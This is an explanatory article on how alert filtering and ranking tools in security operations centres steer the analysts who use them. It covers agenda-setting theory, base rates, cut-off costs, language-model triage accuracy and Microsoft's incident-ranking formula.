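# How alert filtering and ranking tools steer the people who oversee them

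## What alert triage tools do and what it means to set the agenda

An alert triage tool is software that filters, groups, ranks, labels or explains security alerts before or while a person handles them. An alert is a notice from detection software that something may be an attack. Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks on an organisation and responds to them, where analysts investigate them. Many triage tools affect which alerts an analyst sees, in what order, and with what label and suggested response, but cannot block a network address or lock an account. The analyst decides what to do. These tools can still change what a SOC does, because the team responds only to the attacks it looks at.

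### From log entry to response

Suppose that at 03:12 someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account, with the right password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The sign-in service logs the account, time, network address and device. Nobody reads that log entry. Some large enterprises take in tens to hundreds of billions of such events a day, according to practitioner reports cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). The events go to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. One rule covers night-time sign-ins from unfamiliar countries, so the SIEM raises an alert. At this point the security operations center (SOC) knows only that the sign-in matched a rule. The clerk may be on holiday and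 checking a payslip.

Twenty minutes later, the same account starts forwarding its mail to an outside address, and a different security product raises a second alert. Grouping software can join the two into an incident, a set of related alerts that the SOC handles as one case. Microsoft's Defender XDR, a widely sold security suite, requires every alert to belong to an incident. Microsoft says the suite may merge incidents when their alerts share an attacker's network address or when one user or device triggers several alerts within a set period. An analyst who disagrees can move an alert to a different incident.

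Whether anyone recognises the attack can depend on how the software groups alerts. Ndichu and colleagues point out that each step of a long intrusion may look unremarkable alone, and that the steps form an attack through their relation in time and cause. If the software puts the login in one incident and the mail forwarding in another, SOC analysts see two dull incidents and may miss the connection that would have alarmed them.

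The triage tool then scores the incident. If the score is below a chosen cut-off, the tool closes or hides the alerts without a person reading them. If it is above the cut-off, the incident joins the queue, the ordered list of alerts and incidents waiting for an analyst. The tool may attach a label ("possible account takeover, medium severity"), a short explanation and a proposed response. It may also set a default, which is the option already selected or the action that happens if the analyst does nothing.

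In most SOCs, a tier 1 analyst makes the first check, tier 2 investigates the cases that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attacks that raised no alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes that first check firsthand, because two of the researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts during 14 months in a university SOC. For a typical alert, they used outside services to see whether an address had a bad reputation, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified the device with a lookup tool, and found its owner in a registration portal. They spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether an alert came from an intrusion or a harmless event that had triggered a rule.

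The analyst might respond to the payroll login by phoning the clerk, ending the session and disabling the account, or might close the incident as benign. If the tool had recommended disabling the account, closing the incident would be an override, which is a human decision that departs from the tool's ranking, label or recommendation.

### Why a SOC cannot read everything

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), written by SANS instructor Mathias Fuchs and sponsored by the security vendor TandemTrace, centres on a simple calculation. A mid-sized organisation receives 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these take 750 hours, so the organisation would need nearly 94 full-time analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If alerts arrive all week and each analyst works five days in seven, it would need about 131.

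The sponsor sells a product to people who find this number frightening, and the paper uses the TandemTrace platform to illustrate the model it favours, so it is worth testing the result with different inputs. In his summary of the paper, Fuchs says enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day. At only two minutes each, 3,000 alerts would still be a day's work for 12.5 analysts, or 100 hours, and two minutes is barely enough to open the four systems that the university's analysts had to consult. The university's SOC had two full-time analysts and 10 to 20 students who each worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The exact multiple is debatable, but the shortfall is much harder to dispute. The 2025 SANS survey of SOCs is consistent with it. Two-thirds of teams said they could not keep pace, and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated.

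Ndichu and colleagues define a measure that a SOC can track, the uninvestigated rate, as the number of alerts on which nobody reached a decision divided by the total number of alerts. If that rate is above zero, some alerts have been selected over others, with or without a sophisticated tool. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a steady stream of alerts that mostly turn out not to matter start to suppress whole categories, skim by severity and rely on whatever score their existing products supply. Handling alerts in order of arrival is also a form of selection, since it favours those that came in before the team ran out of time. A SOC that switches off its triage tool therefore still selects alerts, but differently and probably less deliberately.

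There is a reasonable case for letting software choose which alerts analysts read. Only a very small share of alerts come from real attacks (the base rate), so an analyst who read alerts at random would waste nearly all of the day. But whoever or whatever selects the alerts gains an influence that the record of analysts' decisions will not show. Political scientists encountered this problem well before security teams did.

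### Power over what comes up for decision

In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who governed New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who proposed policies, who blocked them, and who got their way against opposition in actual decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) accepted that this approach captures one kind of power but argued that it misses another, a group's ability to keep a matter from ever coming to a decision. In a passage reproduced in Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power*, they describe someone who shapes institutions and practices so that the public considers only issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to that person.

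Bachrach and Baratz's criticism of Dahl's method also applies to audits of triage tools. New Haven had a citizens' commission that never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. No one could tell which was true from a list of decisions alone. A SOC manager who finds that analysts overrode the triage tool in 2% of cases (an invented figure) has the same problem. The rate could be that low because the tool is usually right, or because analysts never see the cases on which they would have disagreed.

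Bachrach and Baratz wrote about political elites, but their theory does not exclude software merely because software does not scheme. They allowed for people who dominate without being conscious of it, simply because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. A year later, however, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) reserved "power" for cases where two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of a penalty. A triage tool threatens nobody, so security teams need a looser definition of agenda-setting power: influence over an outcome gained by choosing what others consider, in what order and among which options.

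The second classic account comes from a 1972 study of news by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, which Weiss (2009) summarises in *Agenda-Setting Theory*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much space, time and prominence each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that those voters used. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking by news coverage almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw took up the political scientist Bernard Cohen's 1963 remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

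A correlation of this kind doesn't establish the cause. Editors may follow their readers' worries, or an event such as an earthquake may push the same issue to the top of both lists. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, addressed this problem by editing the news. They recruited residents of the New Haven area, randomly assigned viewing sessions to different versions of the evening bulletin, and spliced in real stories from an archive. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories over four days about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, while 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight national problems, but its position stayed stable in the control group. In a second experiment, added stories moved pollution from fifth to second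 but did not move inflation, which viewers already rated at 18.5 out of 20.

The groups were small, and the main outcome was viewers' opinions about importance rather than their decisions. Still, every inserted story was a genuine broadcast and only the selection differed, so viewers' priorities changed without anyone misleading them. Iyengar and colleagues also found that viewers gave the problems on the altered bulletins more weight when they judged the president's performance. Later research found limits to these effects. Weiss notes that people who find a source less credible, or who disagree with its news values, are less likely to adopt its agenda.

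Writers on digital platforms have since made the connection to software. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes recommender systems as engines that determine what users see first and next, and treats control over limited attention as a new form of social power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and holds that AI systems function as decision-makers when they structure people's choices, even where humans formally keep the final say. That is too strong as a general claim, because it assumes the tool's influence instead of measuring it. How far a given tool makes the decision depends on what the analyst would have done if the alerts had been filtered or ranked differently.

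SOC analysts are better equipped than television viewers to question what they are shown, because they have training, access to the raw logs and a professional duty to be suspicious. But they have only ten minutes to do so, and the queue is often their only view of the network.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, independently of the other three. This general model describes a tool better than the common labels "automated" and "advisory", which suggest there are only two settings.

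Banstola and colleagues, for example, built an AI agent called the Companion during their fieldwork at a university SOC. It takes a ticket (the SOC's record of one alert), gathers the evidence and drafts a report for the analyst.

| Stage | The payroll login | The university's Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting logs, looking up the address and the device | Queries logs, reputation services and device records |
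| Analysing information | Grouping, scoring and labelling the incident | Drafts a verdict: benign, uncertain or malicious |
| Selecting a decision | Proposing to disable the account | Drafts a recommendation, which the analyst keeps or deletes |
| Carrying it out | Disabling the account | None: the agent can only read from the SOC's systems |

The Companion handles most of the first two stages, drafts the outcome of the third and is not used in the fourth. Its builders set that limit deliberately. A run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network.

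Yet much of the Companion's text ended up in the official record. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily, and on 91% of their 108 tickets the closing report reused its text in whole or in part. Analysts kept its verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%. They usually either kept a draft nearly whole or wrote their own, and seldom made light edits.

Analysts sometimes overrode the agent. On 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report with no action. Often the analyst knew something the agent could not look up. The Companion marked 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one detection rule for a type of network tunnel that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own machines.

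Banstola and colleagues, however, saw no case in which an analyst added an action that the Companion had not recommended or chose a stronger one. Every change to its recommendations was towards doing less. Perhaps the Companion already proposed everything worth doing. Or perhaps analysts who start from a finished list cross items off and rarely think of new ones, in which case the tool set the upper limit of the response even though it took no action itself. The study cannot separate these explanations because nobody worked the same tickets without the Companion. Banstola and colleagues do say that its reasoning influenced the analysts who used it. The second explanation would mean a loss of initiative, the ability to decide what to look into and which responses to consider, as distinct from approving what someone or something else proposes.

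The cut-off is hard to place in the four-stage model. Scoring an alert belongs to analysis. But when a tool closes a low-scoring alert that nobody reads, it both selects the SOC's response, which is to do nothing, and carries it out. A product that cannot change anything on the network can still settle thousands of cases a day by closing alerts. Anyone who reads "takes no action" on a data sheet should ask whether the product does this.

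### A test for steering

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raised a long-standing objection to the idea that power can work through things that never happen. It argued that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control with the general bias of a system, and that their approach did not help empirical analysis. The objection has force for a city government like New Haven's, whose history nobody can rerun, but much less for an alert queue, because a security operations center (SOC) can show the same incident to different analysts on different screens.

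Steering, then, is the change in human decisions that a tool's selection, order, wording or defaults cause while the facts of the cases stay the same. To test for it, hold the evidence fixed, change only the presentation, and see whether the decision changes. Write *e* for the evidence that the SOC's systems hold on a case, and *p* and *p′* for two ways of presenting it. Because people are inconsistent, and one analyst may decide the same case differently on Monday and on Friday, the test needs rates across many analysts or many similar cases:

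steering towards decision *d* = Pr(*d* | *e*, *p*) − Pr(*d* | *e*, *p′*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 in 100 analysts disable the clerk's account when the incident is at the top of the queue with "disable account" already ticked, and 35 in 100 do so when it is halfway down with nothing ticked. The combined steering effect of position and the ticked option is 25 percentage points. If no analyst reaches an incident, that counts as a decision not to respond, so the test covers alerts the tool hides as well as those it ranks low. The television experiments used the same design but measured opinions instead of operational decisions.

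Every queue has some order and every form has some starting state, so we can measure how much a tool steers people only by comparing it with a specific alternative, such as order of arrival, the previous vendor's ranking or a random shuffle.

Better information also changes decisions, and nobody should want to prevent that. Suppose the tool finds an approved travel request that puts the clerk in that country this week, and the analyst closes the case. The evidence *e* has grown, and the analyst has responded to a reason. If the request was already on the fourth tab and the tool only moved it to the top of the page, the evidence is the same and the effect is steering, though most people would welcome it.

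Rankings are harder to classify. A high position conveys the tool's estimate that the login is dangerous, which an analyst may sensibly give some weight, but it is not a fact about the login itself. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) provide useful terms for this. Under authority, people comply because they recognise a demand as reasonable by their own values, and the reasoning need not be given as long as someone could supply it. Under manipulation, people comply without recognising the source or exact nature of the demand. False authority falls between the two, because people assume that reasons exist when none do. All three count as steering on the definition above, because the ranking changed the decision while the evidence stayed the same. They differ in whether the analyst could ask why the incident is third in the queue and get an answer that holds up.

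Finding that a tool steers analysts doesn't show whether the tool is good or bad. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports Microsoft's trial of its own product, found that queue order and the explanations attached to verdicts each made analysts more efficient. SOCs buy triage tools for that kind of steering. Martino Banchio of Bocconi University, writing about consumer AI assistants, says the same control over options and their order leads people to better choices when the assistant's aims match theirs, and away from them when they don't. In a SOC, a mismatch can arise without bad faith, for example from a score tuned to last year's attacks or a severity scale that ignores the value of the payroll system.

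Steering is also easy to confuse with automation bias, which is only one way a tool steers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It is a form of overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley class as misuse of automation and blame for monitoring failures and biased decisions. Ndichu and colleagues connect it to opaque tools, and add that opacity can also make analysts distrust a tool that deserves more trust. Training or clearer explanations may reduce automation bias, but a tool would still steer an analyst who checked every claim against the raw logs and was never wrong. At ten minutes an alert, that analyst gets through 48 in an eight-hour shift, about 1% of the 4,500 in the SANS example. Those are the 48 at the top of the list, so the analyst will not reach a payroll login at position 400 during the shift.

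## Deciding how many alerts reach a person

Many alerts in a busy SOC never get a place in the queue, even a low one, because software discards, merges or closes them before an analyst opens it. The software uses suppression rules, removal of duplicates, grouping, scoring and automatic closure. Each step replaces a decision that an analyst would otherwise have to make.

### Five steps that shrink the stream

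A suppression rule makes the software ignore one kind of alert, usually from a named machine or account. An analyst who has closed the same alert about the same backup server forty times writes a rule to stop seeing it. The analyst usually has a good reason. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found that most of what SOC practitioners call false positives are benign triggers, which are correct alarms about behaviour that has a legitimate explanation. But the rule hides every later alert of the same kind, whether or not that explanation still holds, including any that arrive after somebody has broken into the backup server.

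Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. During a warm-up period, the tuned detection rules learned which alerts were triggered by harmless activity and suppressed them. The tuned set-up's recall, the share of attacks it finds, fell by two thirds on attack types that Canale wrote after the tuning.

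Removing duplicate alerts means deciding which differences between them don't matter. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre in Illinois. When an attacker probed 200 machines, the monitoring software could record one summary alert and drop the list of machines. Only 52% of NCSA's 14.4 million alerts included a target. The researchers raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000 by matching alerts to connection logs, but the SOC deletes those logs after two years.

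Grouping determines which alerts an analyst reviews as one case. Canale's simulated analysts open a dossier, which holds all the alerts on one person, device or service within 24 hours. When the software also spread suspicion between linked entities, such as a person and the jobs they run, it found 81% of attacks that crossed several systems, up from 62% with the same signals and the same limit of ten false alarms a day. Grouping can also make analysts miss attacks. If the software puts the payroll clerk's login in one incident with thirty sign-ins from colleagues at a conference abroad, an analyst who recognises the conference closes all thirty-one.

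Scoring gives each case a number. Canale's software keeps a running risk *R* for each entity, and a new signal of weight *w* changes it to 1 − (1 − *R*)(1 − *w*). Suppose the clerk's login and the mail forwarding each have a weight of 0.5. If they happen minutes apart, they bring the risk to 0.75, above the 0.7 at which the software raises an alert. But the risk halves every six hours, so if the forwarding starts six hours after the login, the same two events bring it to 0.625 and the software raises no alert.

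Automatic closure then removes every case that scores below the cut-off.

Some of this work is avoidable. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism that machine-learning tools of this kind are "end of pipe" solutions, which process large numbers of alerts when better detection rules would have produced fewer. The NCSA figures support the criticism, because they include millions of alerts that could be removed without a language model. About 2.5 million reported logging failures, and another 2.7 million came from security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences.

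### One attack in ten thousand

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used a medical example to explain the main difficulty. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that false positives far outnumber true positives.

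The same sum works for an alert filter. Take 10,000 alerts, one of them from a real attack, and a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly passes 1% of everything else. It passes about 100 harmless alerts (9,999 × 0.01) for each real one:

Pr(attack | passed) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

In his own, harsher computing example, Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real.

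A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for alerts. In their 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues report a field measurement of about 0.01%. It comes from the NCSA study, in which Yang and colleagues could link 1,114 of 14,429,534 alerts to successful attacks over 578 days from December 2020. That is 0.0077%, or roughly 1 in 13,000.

However, one break-in through a badly configured database produced 1,101 of the 1,114 attack alerts behind this base rate. A second attack produced 12 and a third produced one. Without the database break-in, the base rate falls below one in a million. The rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Failed attempts accounted for 27% of all alerts, so a SOC that wanted to see those would have a base rate above one in four. A further 24% had no clear cause and may include attacks that the SOC missed. The data also covers only network alerts from a single research centre,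 so another SOC would have to measure its own rate.

The base-rate calculation is rather good news for the organisation in the SANS example, though people often cite it as bad news for filters. Of 4,500 alerts a day, the 99% filter would pass about 45. At ten minutes each, they would take seven and a half hours, so one analyst could do the work of 94. Less accurate filters are the problem. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes a system with 82.8% accuracy and a 12% false-positive rate. Even if it caught every attack, it would pass about 1,200 harmless alerts for each real one at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

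The rarity of real attacks among alerts also makes a tool's closures look better than they are. A tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time. Anyone assessing a tool should therefore ask what share of real attacks it closes, and give little weight to the share of its closures that were correct.

### Deriving the cut-off

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two mistakes a SOC can make: acting on every signal, which is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring signals, which makes the detection system useless. A cut-off determines how many missed attacks the SOC accepts in exchange for fewer false alarms.

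Suppose the tool gives each alert a probability *p* of being an attack. Reviewing a harmless alert wastes an amount *c*, and closing a real attack costs *m*. The expected cost of reviewing is then (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected cost of closing is *pm*. Reviewing is the better choice when

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Let *r* be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a needless review, *m*/*c*. Rearranging gives

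*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless review, the SOC should read everything with a probability above 1%.

Few managers start from *r*. They start from the number of analysts they have. Say the team can read 200 alerts a day, and when the tool sorts the day's alerts by probability, the 200th stands at 4%. The staffing limit has set the cut-off at 4%, and

0.04 = 1/(1 + *r*), so *r* = 1/0.04 − 1 = 24

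The SOC is now behaving as if a missed attack were 24 times as bad as a needless review. If each review takes ten minutes, that makes a missed attack as bad as wasting four hours of an analyst's time. Probably nobody chose that figure, and few people would defend it.

Even if the budget forced the manager's cut-off and nobody believes an attack does only four hours' worth of harm, the ratio is still useful because it is the value of *r* at which the present staffing would be right. If whoever has the authority to set *r* thinks the true value is higher, the SOC needs more analysts or quicker reviews.

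An AI assistant might make reviews faster without closing any alerts itself. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, handled eight real tickets both by hand and with an early version of the university's Companion, and reported a time saving of about 40%. A saving of that size would raise *r* from 24 to 40 and lower the ideal cut-off to 2.4%. The evidence is thin, partly because two of the tool's builders did the timing. On the four tickets they handled with Companion first, the total was 40 minutes with it and 42 by hand, although they already knew the tickets when they worked by hand.

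The formula needs some care in use:

- The cost *m* belongs to the alert, and may be far below the cost of a breach. Missing one of the 1,101 alerts from the database break-in would have mattered little. Missing the only alert from the third attack would have hidden it completely.
- Analysts miss attacks too. If they recognise only half of the real attacks they review, reviewing is worth half as much, and the cut-off for *r* = 24 rises to 1/13, or 7.7%.
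- The score has to be a true probability, so that about 4 in 100 alerts scored at 0.04 prove to be attacks.

A cut-off on a language model's stated confidence also implies a cost ratio. In Canale's basic set-up, the software closed an alert when the model labelled it benign with a confidence of 0.7 or more. If that number were a true probability, the software would close alerts that had up to a 30% chance of being attacks, which would imply an *r* of only 2.3. A stricter version required a confidence of 0.9, which would imply an *r* of 9.

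### What current products close

Automatic handling is older than language models. From 2020, the NCSA's SOC used a router that automatically blocked the addresses behind certain alerts. Yang and colleagues found that it handled 44.9% of alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. About two fifths of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, even though the SOC had designed its rules to be conservative.

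Vendors now have a more ambitious aim, which the software company Elastic calls "Alert Zero". The term means a queue that AI agents and analysts have reduced until only validated attacks remain. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) reports an interview with Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business. According to the company, its software searches raw events, checks risk scores and compares data sources before it flags an attack. On 23 November 2026, *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) reported a technical preview of "AI Workers" that investigate alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence.

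These are a vendor's goal and product description, and they don't establish how many alerts customers let the software close or how many of those are attacks. The two also differ in what they leave to the analyst. A tool that proposes a response lets an analyst accept or reject it, but a queue of only validated attacks requires the software to remove everything else. As with Elastic's queue, the protocol of Microsoft's phishing trial closed emails without a person reading them if the agent judged them harmless.

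If the Alert Zero queue held only alerts with at least a 90% chance of being attacks, the cut-off formula would put *r* at one ninth. That would mean a missed attack does less harm than a needless review, which nobody believes. The goal makes sense only if the software's investigation moves nearly every alert close to 0% or 100%, so that few doubtful alerts are left out of the queue. Whether it can do so is an empirical question.

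### How accurate language-model triage is

Several teams tested large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, on alert triage in 2026. The best scores came from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 135 alerts, each with the network recording needed to judge it. GPT-5 was right on 98% of the alerts from one dataset and 97.1% from another, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96% and 88.6%. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

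However, 41% of those alerts came from attacks, a far higher share than in an ordinary queue. Claude wrongly passed on 7 of the 80 harmless alerts. If only 1 in 10,000 alerts came from an attack, the same error rate would produce about 875 false alerts for each real one. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 attacks and passed on none of the harmless alerts, but 80 alerts are too few to rule out an error rate of 3 or 4%.

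A working analyst has to find the evidence first. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by replaying four days of recorded logs through a SIEM. They ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

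The agents' search records explain part of the failure. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place, for example by searching for the payroll clerk under a misspelt username. Four of the five designs had also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing ends the investigation. Having an agent check its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

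Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA using the same model. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that were attacks. With the model unchanged, most of the difference in results came from the design of the investigation.

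That result looks less remarkable because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the sample's 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that passed every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing which alerts were attacks, but the test is still weak evidence that AIDA can tell an attack from a harmless alert of the same type. On a second scenario with fewer attacks, AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts.

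Canale tested Gemini models in the simulated company and counted lost attacks as well as closed alerts. The language model closed 90% of the false positives it saw. It also removed every alert on 31 to 44% of the attacks it saw, so analysts had no alert from which to find them.

Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached a person regardless of the model's output. Over three simulated periods, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it dismissed four over three new periods. The whole pipeline found 61% of attacks in the first set of periods and 57% in the second, and most of the missed attacks were lost before they reached the model. The pipeline found 17% of attacks of types absent from the tuning. The simulation was also easier than real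 conditions because every system in it kept complete logs.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on a study of 25 people working in SOCs, highlights over-reliance on these tools as a central concern among practitioners. When software closes an alert that no analyst has read, the person relying on the software is whoever set the cut-off, perhaps months earlier.

### What an unfiltered queue loses

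Without a filter, people still act on only some alerts, and they miss attacks too, probably more than a filter would, partly because of exhaustion. Axelsson believed that frequent false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms. He noted that burglars had long known to defeat ordinary alarm systems in the daytime, when false alarms have made the staff lax. In the data breach at the retailer Target, the security software raised alerts, but the SOC failed to act on them.

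Alerts can also go unnoticed for hours because of when they arrive. The NCSA database break-in began at 03:42 and set off its first alert two minutes later, but an analyst didn't recognise it until 07:11. Yang and colleagues found that, among attacks with recorded times, more began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, most often between 8 and 10 in the morning.

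One of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested sent 8.5% of alerts to analysts and missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Analysts who read the same share of alerts at random would miss about 91.5% of the attack alerts. A SOC that cannot read every alert can therefore catch many more attack alerts with even a poor filter than with none.

But an unchanged filter tends to make the same mistake every time, whereas a tired analyst who overlooks one kind of alert may notice it the next day. Of the 26 attack alerts that all five designs missed, 20 came from one activity, scanning of WordPress websites. A filter's mistakes are also harder to see. A manager can count the unread alerts in a backlog, but closed alerts look finished unless someone samples them. If a SOC counts the tool's closures as decisions, its uninvestigated rate can fall to zero on the day the tool goes live, without anyone reading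 more alerts.

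## Ordering the queue

Incidents that get past the filter still compete for analysts' time, and those far enough down the queue go unread.

Microsoft's Defender suite used to put the most recent incident at the top of the queue, according to the company's documentation page *Manage incidents*. In January 2026 Microsoft announced Queue Assistant, which puts the incident with the highest priority score first. Tens of thousands of organisations now have this ranking as their default order. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) then published the scoring method, test results and data on how customers used it in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*. All three work for Microsoft, so these are a vendor's findings about its own product, but the paper includes enough detail for an outsider to check much of the reasoning.

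The ranking estimates how urgently someone should investigate an incident, not whether the incident is a real attack. A genuine attack that can do little harm may therefore rank below a suspicious event on a critical server.

### How the score works

Freitas and colleagues adapted BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words in them. Their software uses components instead of words. A component is a fact about the incident's alerts, such as which detection rule fired, how severe the alert was, what technique the attacker seems to have used, or whether a critical machine was involved. Each component adds to the incident's score:

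contribution = count × rarity × weight

The count rises each time the component appears, but by less each time. Let *f* be the number of appearances, and *L* the incident's total number of components divided by the average for all incidents. Then

count = *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Microsoft sets *k*₁ to 2 and *b* to 0.5. For an incident of average length, *L* is 1 and the formula becomes 3*f*/(*f* + 2). A component that appears once counts 1, one that appears twice counts 1.5, and a noisy rule that fires fifty times still counts less than 3. In an incident twice the average length, a component that appears once counts only 0.75, so incidents gain less from their size.

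Rarity depends on how many incidents contained the component over the past 30 days, across all of Microsoft's customers in a region. If *n* of *N* incidents contained it,

rarity = log((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1))

With natural logarithms, a component found in 1 of every 100 incidents has a rarity of about 4.6, and one found in 1 of every 1,000 has a rarity of about 6.9.

The weight is normally 1, but Microsoft's security researchers can use their judgement to set it anywhere from 0.1 to 2. They mostly lower it, because a rare component isn't necessarily urgent. For example, a rule written by a customer or another vendor may give a routine event an unusual label.

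Suppose the payroll clerk's incident contains two sign-ins from an unfamiliar country and a new mail-forwarding rule. A second incident involves an odd command on a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole network. Both incidents are average in length, and the frequencies are invented.

| Component | Found in | Rarity | Count | Score, all weights 1 | Score, mail forwarding at 1.5 |
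|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll: unfamiliar country | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Payroll: mail forwarding | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| **Payroll total** | | | | **13.8** | **17.3** |
| Server: odd command | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Server: attack technique | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Server: domain controller | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| **Server total** | | | | **16.1** | **16.1** |

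With every weight at 1, the server incident comes first. If a researcher at Microsoft raises the weight on mail forwarding to 1.5, the payroll incident moves ahead of it. If an analyst with time for only one incident then investigates the payroll login, the new weight has steered that decision. The change has also moved every other incident that involves mail forwarding up the queue, at every customer that uses the ranking.

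Two further rules affect which alerts can reach the top. The software keeps only the three rarest components of each family (detection, threat or impact) from any one alert, because a few alerts carry as many as 94 technique labels and would otherwise rank highest on the number of labels alone. It also ignores any component absent from its latest training data, so a new kind of signal adds nothing to the score when it first appears. Training runs daily, so the signal should start to count soon afterward.

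### Agreement with experts

To test the ranking, Freitas and colleagues had security experts review the queues of 1,000 customer organisations. The experts went through every active incident in each queue and ranked the 20 that analysts should look at first. They considered urgency, possible harm to the business, signs that an attack was still going on and whether anyone had already contained it. They could not see the tool's scores or any other ranking. The researchers then checked how much of each method's top ten matched the experts'.

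| Order of the queue | Match with the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| By time | 13.7% |
| Most alerts first | 46.7% |
| Highest severity first | 52.1% |
| Standard BM25 | 78.6% |
| BM25 with the researchers' weights | 90.3% |
| Full Microsoft ranking | 92.8% |

Of the 10,000 places in the 1,000 top-ten lists, sorting by severity filled about 4,790 with incidents that the experts had left out of their own top ten. Microsoft's ranking filled about 720 with such incidents. Most of the urgent incidents that the tool ranked too low were probably not far down, since its top 20 had a 96.9% match with the experts' top 20.

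Time order, which many people would think of as neutral, did barely better than chance. A burst of routine alerts can push an urgent incident off the first screen.

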